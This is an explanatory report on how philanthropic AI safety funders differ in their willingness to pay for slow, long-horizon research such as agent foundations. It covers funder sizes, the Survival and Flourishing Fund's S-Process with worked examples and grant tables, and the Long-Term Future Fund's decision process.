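# How philanthropic AI safety funders differ in their appetite for long-horizon research

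## What counts as a long-horizon bet, and who pays for AI safety research

AI safety research is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through human misuse or by pursuing goals nobody intended. AI companies and governments pay for part of it. A handful of foundations and a handful of philanthropists who made fortunes in technology pay for much of the rest. They give money to universities, nonprofit laboratories and independent researchers.

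These donors differ in how long they will wait for results. Some mostly pay for tests of AI models already on the market, while others also pay for mathematics that may need ten years to become useful, if it ever does. The right balance depends partly on *timelines*, meaning a person's probabilities for when AI powerful enough to transform or endanger society will arrive. Many experts now think such AI could arrive within a few years, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). A donor who agrees has a reason to prefer research that is useful soon.

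### Payoff lag

*Near-term empirical work* consists of experiments, evaluations and tools applied to AI systems that exist now. For example, a funder might pay a small team for six months to find out whether a new language model can break into computer networks without human help. The team writes test tasks, runs the model on them and reports how often it succeeds. The developer can act on the results within weeks by tightening safeguards or delaying a release. The results also soon become outdated, because a stronger model will probably replace this one within a year or so.

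Suppose a funder pays three mathematicians for four years to work out what it means for a system to have a goal, and when that goal stays fixed as the system learns. Their field is *agent foundations*, mathematical and philosophical research on what goals, agency and reasoning are, which its practitioners hope will apply to AI of any design. It is a branch of conceptual alignment research, which proceeds mainly by argument and theory. A theorem from this work can't make an AI system safer as soon as it is proved. Someone has to show that its assumptions hold, at least roughly, for the neural networks that companies train, then turn it into a training method or a test that developers have to adopt. Each step can take years, and each can fail.

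The *payoff lag* is the time between paying for research and being able to use its results to make AI systems safer. It is a matter of months for the network-intrusion test and might be a decade for the theory. A *long-horizon bet* is a grant whose main benefit the funder expects only after several years of further work.

Funders support both near-term and long-horizon work. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies and several philanthropies back, paid the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign to evaluate the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate a computer (Frontier Model Forum, *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, 2025). The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommended grant of $140,000 to the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, a small group developing a mathematical theory of agents.

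### Slow, speculative and long-running research

People often talk about long-horizon research as if it were the same thing as speculative research, or as research on long grants. A little notation helps to keep these apart. Write $p$ for the chance that a project succeeds, $L$ for its payoff lag, $T$ for the time until powerful AI arrives, and $V$ for the value of having the result in hand by then. If the result is worthless after that date, and if the project's success has nothing to do with the date, the grant is worth roughly

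$$p \times P(T > L) \times V.$$

*Speculativeness* means a low $p$. Timelines enter the expression only through $P(T > L)$, the probability that the result is ready in time. The grant's duration, meaning the months of salary and computing it covers, does not appear in the expression.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. A prototype lie detector for language models has a 10% chance of working and would be usable in a year. A theory project has a 20% chance of working and would take eight years to become useful. A donor thinks it 90% likely that powerful AI is more than a year away and 50% likely that it is more than eight years away. If either result would be worth $V$ before powerful AI arrives and nothing afterwards, the detector is worth $0.09V$ to this donor and the theory project $0.10V$. If the donor's timelines shorten and the two probabilities fall to 80% and 20%,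 the detector is worth $0.08V$ and the theory project $0.04V$. The shorter timelines reduce the theory project's value by 60% and the detector's by about 11%, although the detector is less likely to work.

The expression is crude, because a half-finished theory or a late result may still have some value. But it is enough to show that a donor can accept losing most bets and still be impatient. The Transformative AI Fund, a new fund for early-stage projects, is a fair example. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), most of the fund's grants are expected to return little or nothing, and the occasional great success has to make up for the others. Yet the main argument for the fund is that it is needed soon, because a wave of donations may be coming, new organisations have to exist before they can absorb it, and the next 12 to 18 months may matter disproportionately.

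How long a grant lasts can also differ from how long its research takes to become useful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the capabilities of current AI systems, has a three-year, $68 million renewal from Coefficient Giving, much of it for benchmarking and data that people can use as soon as they are published. A funder who gives a theorist a six-month stipend to try to prove something that might matter in ten years is still making a long-horizon bet.

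The "long-term" in the Long-Term Future Fund's name refers to the fund's purpose, not to how long its projects take to pay off. *Closing the LTFF* (2026) describes the remit of the fund, one of the older funders in the field, as "broadly longtermist". Longtermism is the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority, and a project that pays off in three months can serve that purpose as well as one that pays off in thirty years.

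In practice, slow research also tends to be speculative. Agent foundations is usually both, and an evaluation of a current model is usually neither. This overlap is probably why people confuse the two properties, and it makes it hard to tell from a rejection letter whether a funder doubted that a project would work or doubted that it would work in time.

### The funders and their size

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2025 it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field), typically through grants to nonprofits, and it is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about ten times what the Survival and Flourishing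 Fund recommended in its whole 2025 round.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for applicants and donors, compares many of the funders. In the table below, the figures for Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund come from the organisations themselves. The rest come from the digest, whose compiler warns that many are best guesses. Longview's 2026 figure, for instance, is double the growth in a running total over the first half of the year.

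| Funder | Given or committed in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34M | $20M–40M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20M |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, mostly to nonprofits and small research groups. According to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, its expected total for 2026 includes $6 million to $12 million for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The amount available for AI safety may therefore be smaller than in 2025.

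The Long-Term Future Fund, which ran on donations from the public, worked at a different scale. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* counts more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, or about $43,000 a grant and less than $4 million a year. The fund usually supported individuals or brand-new projects. Its managers announced in 2026 that they were closing it, and the Transformative AI Fund starts in much the same niche with about $1 million.

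Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, funds mainly academics. Its AI safety programme began with 27 projects and $10 million (Schmidt Sciences, *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025). For example, Schmidt Sciences recently awarded $300,000 to Aylin Caliskan at the University of Washington to study when language models reason towards a conclusion they are already inclined to reach (Tech Policy Lab, *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award*, 2026).

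The AI Safety Fund is the only funder here that gets part of its money from AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support it alongside philanthropic partners, and the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page gives a total of a little over $10 million since October 2023. Its latest 11 grantees, which include universities, nonprofits and companies, shared more than $5 million, mostly for testing and monitoring current systems.

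Two other funders have no row in the digest. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, supports young academics as well as research and policy groups. Most of its wealth comes from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network. The Cooperative AI Foundation began with a $15 million commitment from the organisation now called Macroscopic and pays researchers who study how AI systems cooperate or come into conflict. In 2026 the foundation joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others in a call for research on large numbers of interacting AI agents, with awards of up to $300,000 or $1 million, according to the University at Albany's notice *Schmidt Sciences and Others*.

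The remaining donors are new to the field or have recently become large in it. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy people on where to give, and also runs its own funds. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit particularly interested in AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI and plans to fund biosecurity, cybersecurity and the safety of AI models. Lightcone Commons pools money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others, and takes applications from individuals and companies as well as charities.

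Adding up these figures would overstate the total, because the same money can be counted under more than one funder. Tallinn, for example, funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund and has also put money into the AI Safety Fund and Lightcone Commons.

### Signs of a funder's appetite

A funder's appetite for long-horizon bets shows in its stated goals, the work it funds, and the length and conditions of its funding commitments. These signs can conflict, as they do for Schmidt Sciences.

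Among the programme's goals is work on trustworthy AI that is "resistant to obsolescence from fast-evolving technology", according to Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*. The same page argues that companies have too little reason to pay for science whose benefits are diffuse or far off. That sounds patient. But the projects listed there mostly concern today's language models and the agents that people build from them, with titles such as *Will Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Significantly Improve Safety?* (Some of those findings may outlast the models, so this is evidence about payoff lag, and not proof.)

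Schmidt Sciences invites proposals for projects lasting one to three years, with budgets that can reach $5 million or more. However, it pays for multi-year projects as a series of one-year gifts. Later years "are not assured", according to the *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), and each depends on the progress the team reports. A theorist with no results to report after twelve months might reasonably regard the award as a one-year grant. Schmidt Sciences makes exceptions where the law requires a university to hold several years of salary before hiring.

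Funding can also depend on how much other donors give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in 2025, including $9.71 million in matching pledges. Tallinn pays these only to the extent that outside donors also give, so more than a quarter of the recommended total might not be paid in full.

### Sorting grants by horizon

A funder's grants ought to be the best of these signs, since they commit money. But grant lists rarely give a time horizon, and many do not describe the research either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list gives the purpose of its grants as "General support", sometimes followed by the name of a programme or lead researcher. The entry for METR, which measures what current AI models can do, has the same wording as the entry for a laboratory that does only theoretical work.

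The same organisation can therefore look different in two funders' grant lists. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, received money from the AI Safety Fund for a named project on attacks against language models, which is clearly near-term empirical work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommended $919,000 in general support for FAR.AI, which the group may spend on near-term or long-horizon research.

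The share of the 2025 round that went to agent foundations and closely related theory depends on how recipients are classified. Seven entries, totaling $1.67 million or about 5% of the round, went to people or groups who mainly do this work: two for the Agent Foundations Field Network, and one each for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, the Eisenstat Research Program, John Wentworth, David Lorell and James Payor. Two larger recipients are harder to classify. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was for many years the home of agent foundations but now works mostly on policy and public communication, while Principles of Intelligence (listed under its older name, PIBBSS) supports researchers of several kinds. Counting both in full raises the total to $4.29 million, or about 12%. The list doesn't include enough information to determine which figure is more accurate, and one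 could reasonably defend others.

Project titles give only limited evidence of how long research will take to produce useful results. The Schmidt Sciences list includes *Long-Term Safety Behavior of Agents*, where "long-term" seems to describe how long an AI agent runs rather than how long the research will take to be useful. *Formal Verification of Software* could describe a tool for next year or a twenty-year programme. Even a full proposal would contain only the applicant's guess at how long that will take, and applicants have good reason to guess low when writing to an impatient funder.

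Some grants never appear on public lists. Longview reports on its private funds only to their donors, which lets it use the funds for "higher-variance, ambitious, or confidential projects", according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Higher-variance projects are more speculative, but they don't necessarily take longer to produce results. If private money also favours slow research, public lists will make philanthropic funders as a whole look less willing to support it than they are.

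## The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn has helped direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026). He leaves most of the choosing to a panel of outside evaluators, called *Recommenders*, whom he and the fund's organisers invite for each grant round. Software then turns the panel's judgements into grants. This method, called the *S-Process* (for "Simulation Process"), matters to long-horizon research because a project can win a large grant even if most of the panel would rather fund something else.

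### How the S-Process works

Twelve Recommenders took part in the 2025 round, six on the Main Track and three on each of two smaller tracks. Freedom Track Recommenders look for work that prevents concentrations of authority, and Fairness Track Recommenders look for ways of using AI to help people with little power. Recommenders on every track can fund any eligible applicant. To guarantee that Recommenders look at their application, applicants need a speculation grant, a fast grant that one trusted individual can approve. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says Recommenders have to skim every application that has one but don't have to study them all.

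Each Recommender then draws up a *marginal utility function* for each applicant. This is a curve, $u_{ij}(x)$, giving the value that Recommender $i$ puts on the next dollar for applicant $j$ once $j$ has $x$ dollars. The curve normally slopes downwards. For example, the first $100,000 might keep a researcher from having to quit, while the tenth $100,000 might go into a reserve.

Tallinn also draws up a curve for each Recommender. The curve $v_i(y)$ shows the value he places on letting Recommender $i$ direct one more dollar after directing $y$ dollars. These curves determine how much of the budget each Recommender controls.

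The software then lets the Recommenders take turns (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). On Recommender $i$'s turn, it gives some of $i$'s money to whichever applicant has the highest $u_{ij}(x_j)$, where $x_j$ is the total applicant $j$ has received so far, including from other Recommenders. It continues until the money runs out.

The first result is only a simulation. The Recommenders review it, vote on which applications to discuss, argue about them and revise their curves, and then the software runs again. Their numbers become final at the end of the last meeting. Tallinn can also revise his own curves and adjust the grants at the end. He can also ignore the process, as he did in late 2023, when he gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the round had finished. The S-Process later recommended $223,000.

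Since 2024 the software has also included a *Synthetic Mean Recommender*, an artificial participant whose curves are the average of everyone else's. It directed $3.58 million in 2025.

### How one enthusiast can fund a theory group

Suppose Tallinn has $600,000 to give and lets three Recommenders direct $200,000 each, in $100,000 instalments. The invented scores below show how much each Recommender values the first instalment to each applicant. Every instalment an applicant receives, from anyone, lowers its score by one point with all three.

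| Recommender | Evaluation laboratory | Policy institute | Theory group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Ben | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Chloe | 6 | 5 | 10 |

Ana goes first and funds the laboratory. Ben funds the policy institute and Chloe funds the theory group. By Ana's second turn, her rating of the laboratory has dropped to 9 and her rating of the policy institute to 8, so she funds the laboratory again. Ben and Chloe also fund their favourites again. Each applicant ends up with $200,000.

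If the three had averaged their scores and funded whatever scored highest, the theory group would have received nothing. Its average is 4.3, compared with 8.3 for the laboratory and 8 for the policy institute, and those two would each have received $300,000 before their averages fell to 4.3.

Chloe could fund the theory group even if she initially preferred the laboratory. Suppose she initially scores the laboratory at 10.5. By her first turn, Ana has already given it $100,000, which lowers Chloe's score for it to 9.5, so Chloe funds the theory group. Popular applicants attract money early, which pushes anyone with an unusual second choice towards that choice.

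Chloe can't get more for the theory group by exaggerating, because only the order of her own scores matters during her turns. A score of 1,000 would have the same effect as 10. She might, however, gain by pretending not to care about something the others will pay for anyway. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) draws on four rounds of experience with the fund to argue that people can play honestly and get good results, since the ways of gaming the system tend to be obvious.

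Tallinn's view of Chloe does matter. If he thinks her judgement is poor and moves $100,000 of her budget to Ana, the theory group gets $100,000 and the laboratory gets $300,000. He could also cut or raise the theory grant himself at the end.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is designed to favour projects that at least one Recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. Recommenders can publicly disendorse a grant, but this doesn't block it. In 2025, Ovelle Bio, a fertility biotechnology company, received a $667,000 recommendation even though at least two Recommenders disendorsed it.

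The S-Process helps projects that divide opinion, whether the research is slow or fast. A ten-year theory project that all twelve Recommenders consider mildly promising would probably get nothing. It needs at least one Recommender who really wants to fund it, and the panel changes from round to round.

### Tallinn's stated priorities

Tallinn publishes his philanthropic priorities to guide applicants and Recommenders. Shapira, a podcast host and one of the Main Track Recommenders for 2026, summarises them in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026). According to Shapira, Tallinn's top priority is to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, and Tallinn divides this work into restrictive and constructive efforts. Restrictive efforts slow or control AI development, for instance through liability laws, limits on training runs or a global off switch. Constructive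 efforts assume that powerful AI may come anyway and try to make it go well. They include hardware that can shut itself down, better collective human intelligence, and AI with quantitative safety guarantees that people can read and check.

Shapira's summary gives no time horizon for any of this work, and the two categories don't group it by how long it would take. A liability law might pass next year, while an off switch that every major government accepts could take a decade of diplomacy. AI with real safety guarantees would probably need mathematics that nobody has developed yet.

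Tallinn comes closest to giving a timeline when he writes that "literally everyone under the age of 60 is personally at risk". A 60-year-old can expect to live another twenty years or more, so his statement is compatible with danger in either 2028 or 2045. It gives a Recommender little reason to rule out a project that needs eight years.

Tallinn has also recommended concentrating on "the world where you can still make a difference", in a remark that Estonian World repeats from *TIME* magazine. This could be a case for slow research, since a donor who can do nothing if powerful AI arrives next year may as well plan for a later arrival. It could also be a case for doing whatever helps soonest, and the remark is too short to show which he meant.

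The restrictive efforts provide a better argument for funding slow research, whether or not Tallinn has it in mind. If they work, powerful AI arrives later, which most helps projects that take a long time to pay off. In the earlier example with a lie detector and a theory project, a donor's timelines shortened. If they lengthen instead, the chance of having more than one year might rise from 80% to 90%, and the chance of having more than eight years from 20% to 50%. The detector's expected value would then rise by about 12%, and the theory project's by 150%. A donor who funds restrictive efforts and thinks they may succeed therefore has some reason to fund theory too.

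### Agent foundations in the 2025 round

The seven grants counted earlier as agent foundations came to $1.67 million. Live Theory and the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute arguably belong with them, and adding these two brings the total to $1.88 million, or 5.5% of the $34.33 million round. The table breaks this money down by who recommended it, in thousands of dollars. The Fairness Track gave nothing to these nine. The amounts for each recipient come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the totals are sums of those amounts.

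| Recipient | Main Track | Freedom Track | Synthetic Mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | 251 | 195 | 147 | 593 |
| John Wentworth | 108 | 120 | 30 | 258 |
| David Lorell | 80 | 110 | 40 | 230 |
| James Payor | 105 | 34 | 63 | 202 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network, technical research | 43 | 97 | 25 | 165 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | 47 | 71 | 22 | 140 |
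| Live Theory | 69 | 59 | 0 | 128 |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | 85 | 0 | 0 | 85 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network, algorithm design | 0 | 64 | 15 | 79 |
| **Total** | **788** | **750** | **342** | **1,880** |

The work varies. Wentworth and Lorell study when two minds will divide the world into the same concepts, which might one day help people interpret what an AI system is thinking about. Sam Eisenstat, a mathematician long associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also works on a theory of concepts. Payor is known for a result in logic about when programs that can reason about each other will cooperate. Live Theory explores what theory might look like if AI could adapt it to each new situation, and is perhaps closer to philosophy than to mathematics. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute is the hardest of the nine to classify.

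Applicants can receive more than the final recommendation, because they keep a speculation grant that turns out to be larger. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had already been promised $235,000 and Payor $210,000. With those amounts, the total is $2.04 million, about 5.8% of what the fund expected to pay out.

The figure also depends on Missing Measures, whose $338,000 grant has no stated purpose beyond general support. If it works on agent foundations, the share of recommended money rises from 5.5% to 6.5%.

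Including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's $1.61 million would make a much larger difference, nearly doubling the share to about 10%. But a general support grant pays for the recipient's current work, and the institute now mostly argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, so most of this money is for near-term political work. The institute still hosts some theoretical work. Half of Eisenstat's grant goes through it, and that money is already in the table under his name.

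### The wider theory groups

Four more recipients lean towards theory but do not focus solely on agent foundations. Principles of Intelligence received $1.01 million, largely to bring researchers from fields such as biology and physics into AI safety. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group in Prague received $706,000 to study how large numbers of humans and AI systems affect one another. Timaeus ($276,000) uses a branch of mathematical learning theory to study how neural networks develop during training. The Topos Institute ($220,000) works on category theory, an abstract kind of mathematics, and how it can be used to model complicated systems.

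Together they received $2.22 million, or 6.5% of the round. Adding the nine agent-foundations grants brings the total to $4.10 million, about 12%, excluding the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Not all of this is long-horizon research. Timaeus runs experiments on existing language models, so some of its results could be useful within a year or two. Much of the money for Principles of Intelligence supports people at the start of their careers, and no one knows what they will work on in five years. The 12% is probably best treated as an upper bound on slow theory as a whole, and the 5.5% as a figure for its most recognisable part.

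### Who on the panel supported theory

The Freedom Track provided 95% of the money for the four wider groups. For Principles of Intelligence, it recommended $1,002,000, while the Main Track recommended $12,000. This looks much like the case of Chloe and her theory group. The Freedom Track had three Recommenders: Nell Watson, Zvi Mowshowitz and one who was anonymous. The fund publishes totals for each track but not for each person, so an outsider can't tell whether one of them was responsible for these recommendations or all three agreed. Mowshowitz clearly takes the area seriously, since his guide for donors, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025), has a separate section for organisations doing mathematics, decision theory and agent foundations.

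The track's name explains very little here, since a Recommender could have supported category theory without believing that it promotes liberty. The Survival and Flourishing Fund notes that Recommenders supported work well outside their own tracks that year. This track's Recommenders directed $13.99 million, although the fund had planned on $2 million to $4 million.

The nine agent-foundations grants had broader support. They received 5.3% of the money that the Main Track directed, 5.4% of the Freedom Track's and 9.6% of the Synthetic Mean Recommender's. If one enthusiast had secured these grants despite a sceptical panel, the Synthetic Mean would probably have given them a smaller share than the tracks did, as in the invented example. The evidence isn't decisive, because two or three very high sets of scores can also raise an average. Still, Eisenstat received six-figure sums from the Main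 Track, the Freedom Track and the Synthetic Mean, so at least two people must have wanted to fund him.

Two of the four Main Track Recommenders who agreed to be named in 2025, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and know agent foundations about as well as anyone. Their institute received only $46,000 from the Main Track and $1.56 million from the Freedom Track. A critic could object that the panel included people sympathetic to the field, though a supporter could answer that almost anyone able to understand this work is sympathetic to it in some way.

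### Policy, forecasting and evaluation

Even so, the largest grant in the round, $2.04 million to the AI Futures Project, was bigger than all nine agent-foundations grants combined. The project forecasts how AI might develop over the next few years. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, received $750,000.

Policy received even more funding. Nine policy organisations, including the AI Policy Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a centre at the RAND Corporation, received a total of $7.33 million, which is 21% of the round and almost four times the amount for agent foundations. This total excludes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and several smaller policy groups. The policy funding fits Tallinn's interest in restrictive efforts, most of which need laws or treaties.

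Funding for agent foundations was closer to funding for evaluation than one might expect. The evaluation group METR received $548,000, less than Eisenstat's programme, and Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous behaviour in AI systems, received $1.13 million. The nine agent-foundations grants total more than these two combined, but less than the $2.60 million reached by adding FAR.AI's $919,000. The curves measure the value of *additional* money, and METR has many other donors while a theorist may have almost none, so the amounts don't show that the panel thought Eisenstat's work more valuable than METR's.

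*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025) uses the software to simulate how the panel would have distributed another $15 million. METR would have gained the most, $1.21 million, more than twice its actual grant. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, would have received $950,000, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety $840,000. Timaeus would have received another $450,000 and the Topos Institute another $260,000, both more than their original grants. But the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute and the foundation that hosts Payor's research would each have gained only $40,000. These small additions may mean that the panel thought the theorists already had most of the money they could use, since a three-person group can spend only so much.

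### Theory grants before 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed about $18 million in 2022, $42 million in 2023 (including $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants, a parallel programme funded mainly by Tallinn) and $24 million in 2024, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The next table compares the 2025 round with the two main rounds before it. The percentages are calculated from the grant lists, including the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

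| Round | Recommended in total | Agent foundations | Wider theory groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023, with Lightspeed Grants | $18.78M | $0.86M (4.6%) | $0.89M (4.7%) |
| 2024 | $19.01M | $0.16M (0.8%) | $0.62M (3.3%) |
| 2025 | $34.33M | $1.88M (5.5%) | $2.22M (6.5%) |

Support for theory fell sharply in 2024 and then recovered. Agent foundations received about twice as much money in 2025 as in late 2023, but its share of the round was only slightly higher, and even that rise depends on how one 2023 grant is classified. The 2023 figure covers Orthogonal, a group that tried to design safe AI from mathematical first principles, as well as Payor and a researcher named Jha. It leaves out a $269,200 grant on the same list labelled "Hebbar Cognition Theory". If that grant counts as agent foundations, the 2023 share is 6% and the share fell slightly by 2025.

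All of the agent-foundations money in the 2023 row came from Lightspeed Grants. Lightspeed decided first, and the S-Process panel took its grants into account to avoid funding the same people twice, so the lack of agent-foundations grants from the panel doesn't mean that it turned the theorists down.

The 2024 figure comes from only two recipients, Eisenstat with $103,000 and the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute with $53,000. Wentworth, Lorell, Payor and the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory aren't on that year's list. They may have applied and been turned down, or may have had money from elsewhere and not applied. The 2024 list also includes $197,000 for the Alignment Research Center, whose mathematical work is meant to explain the behaviour of neural networks. Counting it would raise the wider groups' share from 3.3% to 4.3%.

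Eisenstat and the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute allow a fairer comparison because both received grants in both years. In 2024 all of their recommended money came from the Freedom Track, but in 2025 the Main Track gave them a combined $336,000. The share of the Freedom Track's money that went to agent foundations hardly changed, from 4.7% in 2024 to 5.4% in 2025.

The most obvious difference between the two years is who sat on the panel. Watson and Mowshowitz served on the Freedom Track in both years, but the Main Track Recommenders named in 2024 (Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd and Deger Turan) are not among the four named in 2025. With a few Recommenders anonymous and only two recipients to compare, this is suggestive at best. The applications may also have improved, or Eisenstat may have asked for more. But a change of panel is enough to explain most of the rise, and if it does, the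 fund's appetite for theory varies with its Recommenders.

The 2024 Main Track did fund some mathematical research. It provided all $343,000 of Timaeus's grant that year and most of the Alignment Research Center's. Both organizations study neural networks directly, so the Recommenders may have been willing to fund theory as long as it had some connection to the systems that companies build.

Competition has also grown. Mowshowitz had trouble finding worthy applicants when he first served as a Recommender in 2021, but he found plenty in 2024 and even more in 2025. A theory group now has to beat stronger rivals to keep a 5% share of the round.

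### The 2026 rounds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to announce the Main Round's recommendations in September 2026 and recommendations from three themed rounds by the end of November. The Main Round has an estimated $14 million to $28 million across the same three tracks.

The Freedom Track's estimate for 2026 is $2 million to $4 million, the same as in 2025, when its Recommenders went far over it. If they keep to it this time, the four wider theory groups would struggle to get as much again, because the $2.1 million the track gave them in 2025 would use up at least half of its budget. Principles of Intelligence would then have to turn to the Main Track, which gave it almost nothing in 2025.

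One of the themed rounds offers $2 million to $4 million for a different kind of long-horizon work: human self-enhancement, or technologies that improve people's bodies and minds, along with philosophical work on how to use them. The organisers argue that smarter humans would have a better chance of keeping pace with AI, economically and otherwise. The low end of the round's budget is slightly more than the combined total of the nine agent-foundations grants in 2025.

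Some of this work could produce results quickly. The organisers' historical examples include paper and eyeglasses, and a software tool that helps people reason better might take a year to build. But the organisers are especially interested in intelligence enhancement, and the biological routes to it are very slow and seem to take much longer than even agent foundations research. A company might need five or ten years to develop a technique that helps parents have children who are likely to be more intelligent. The children would then need about twenty years to grow up before any of them could work on AI safety.

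A donor with short timelines can hardly justify such a project on AI safety grounds. It makes more sense to someone who thinks that AI development can be slowed for decades, or that current researchers won't solve the problem however long they have. It may also be worth funding for its other benefits, such as better health, which don't depend on when powerful AI arrives. A theorem about the goals of artificial agents would have fewer other benefits if it came too late to improve safety.

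The self-enhancement round also has its own Recommenders, chosen for their knowledge of the subject, so applicants don't have to compete with METR for a busy generalist's attention. Tallinn has used the same approach for AI hardware. *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* describes a separate round that he, the Future of Life Institute and the donor Blake Borgeson funded in 2024 for devices that could verify how people use AI chips (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024). That round distributed $4.1 million, about a fifth as much as the main round. Agent foundations has never had its own round, so its share still depends on who joins the general panel each year.

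## The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund took applications all year, so a theorist could apply between the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds. It operated from 2017 until August 2026 and specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects, for which it had few rivals during much of that time. The fund backed some very slow research, including work that its managers couldn't follow, but it usually paid for a year or less at a time.

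### How the fund decided

The fund originally held three rounds a year, with about 50 applications in each. Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, replaced the rounds with a form that stayed open all year. The chair assigned each application to one fund manager, the principal investigator, who read the proposal, checked the budget and scored the application. Zhang (2023) wrote in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* that two or three people typically scored each application, and more if it was large or close to the funding threshold. But another manager in the same session said that only one person evaluated most grants, and the chair then checked the result.

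An application succeeded if its estimated value per dollar met the *funding bar*, the minimum a funder will accept. Managers rarely calculated this value explicitly, and one guessed that they did so for 5% to 20% of grants. Another usually compared an application with an imagined grant that only just deserved funding. If the application cost three times as much, he asked whether he would rather fund it or three of the imagined grants.

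This kind of comparison leaves the delay before research pays off to each manager's intuition. When a reader asked about timelines in the 2023 session, one manager put his median at around 15 years. The reader thought that alignment research might no longer have time to produce results, and that the fund should instead pay for efforts to win a global moratorium. A manager replied that few decisions would probably change if the date by which powerful AI was 10% likely moved by a few years. That is reasonable for a one-year project but less convincing for a ten-year theory project, which has a better than even chance of finishing in time if the median is 15 years away and a worse than even chance if it is eight.

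Most of the fund's managers had other jobs and worked on it for between three and ten hours a week. EA Funds, the organisation that ran the fund, has listed managers employed at METR, the Center for AI Policy and an AI safety laboratory in Cambridge. Caleb Parikh, the fund's last chair, defends this arrangement in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. He argues that full-time grantmakers don't spend enough time doing technical work or building organisations to develop deep views of their own, so they struggle to back promising ideas that have low status.

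One manager's strong support could often be enough for the fund to make a grant. In their report on the fund's grants from May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe an application for $99,330 from Alignment Ecosystem Development, a group that maintains websites for people entering AI safety. The principal investigator strongly supported it, but the two other managers who studied it closely doubted that it met the bar for funding. It passed when the managers voted. Their general policy was to lean towards funding when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, because they thought excitement was a better sign of a great success than mild agreement.

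The Survival and Flourishing Fund has the same preference but gives its enthusiasts more freedom, because each Recommender directs a share of the money without needing to win a vote. Zhang guessed in 2023 that its grants were worse on average than the Long-Term Future Fund's, because he thought some were rather bad and hadn't seen enough great ones to make up for them. He admitted that he knew less about that fund than about others, and he was comparing it with his own fund.

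### What the fund was for

Between March 2022 and March 2023, the fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million, or $34,600 each on average. In 2020, it received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million.

The managers justified grants this small largely by the recipients' potential. One manager wrote in the 2023 session that, for many recipients of a typical borderline alignment grant, most of the expected benefit came from the chance that they would turn out to be surprisingly good at research, and less came from the work they did during the grant. On this view, even a six-month stipend for a quick experiment is partly a long-horizon bet, because nobody will know for years whether it launched an important career.

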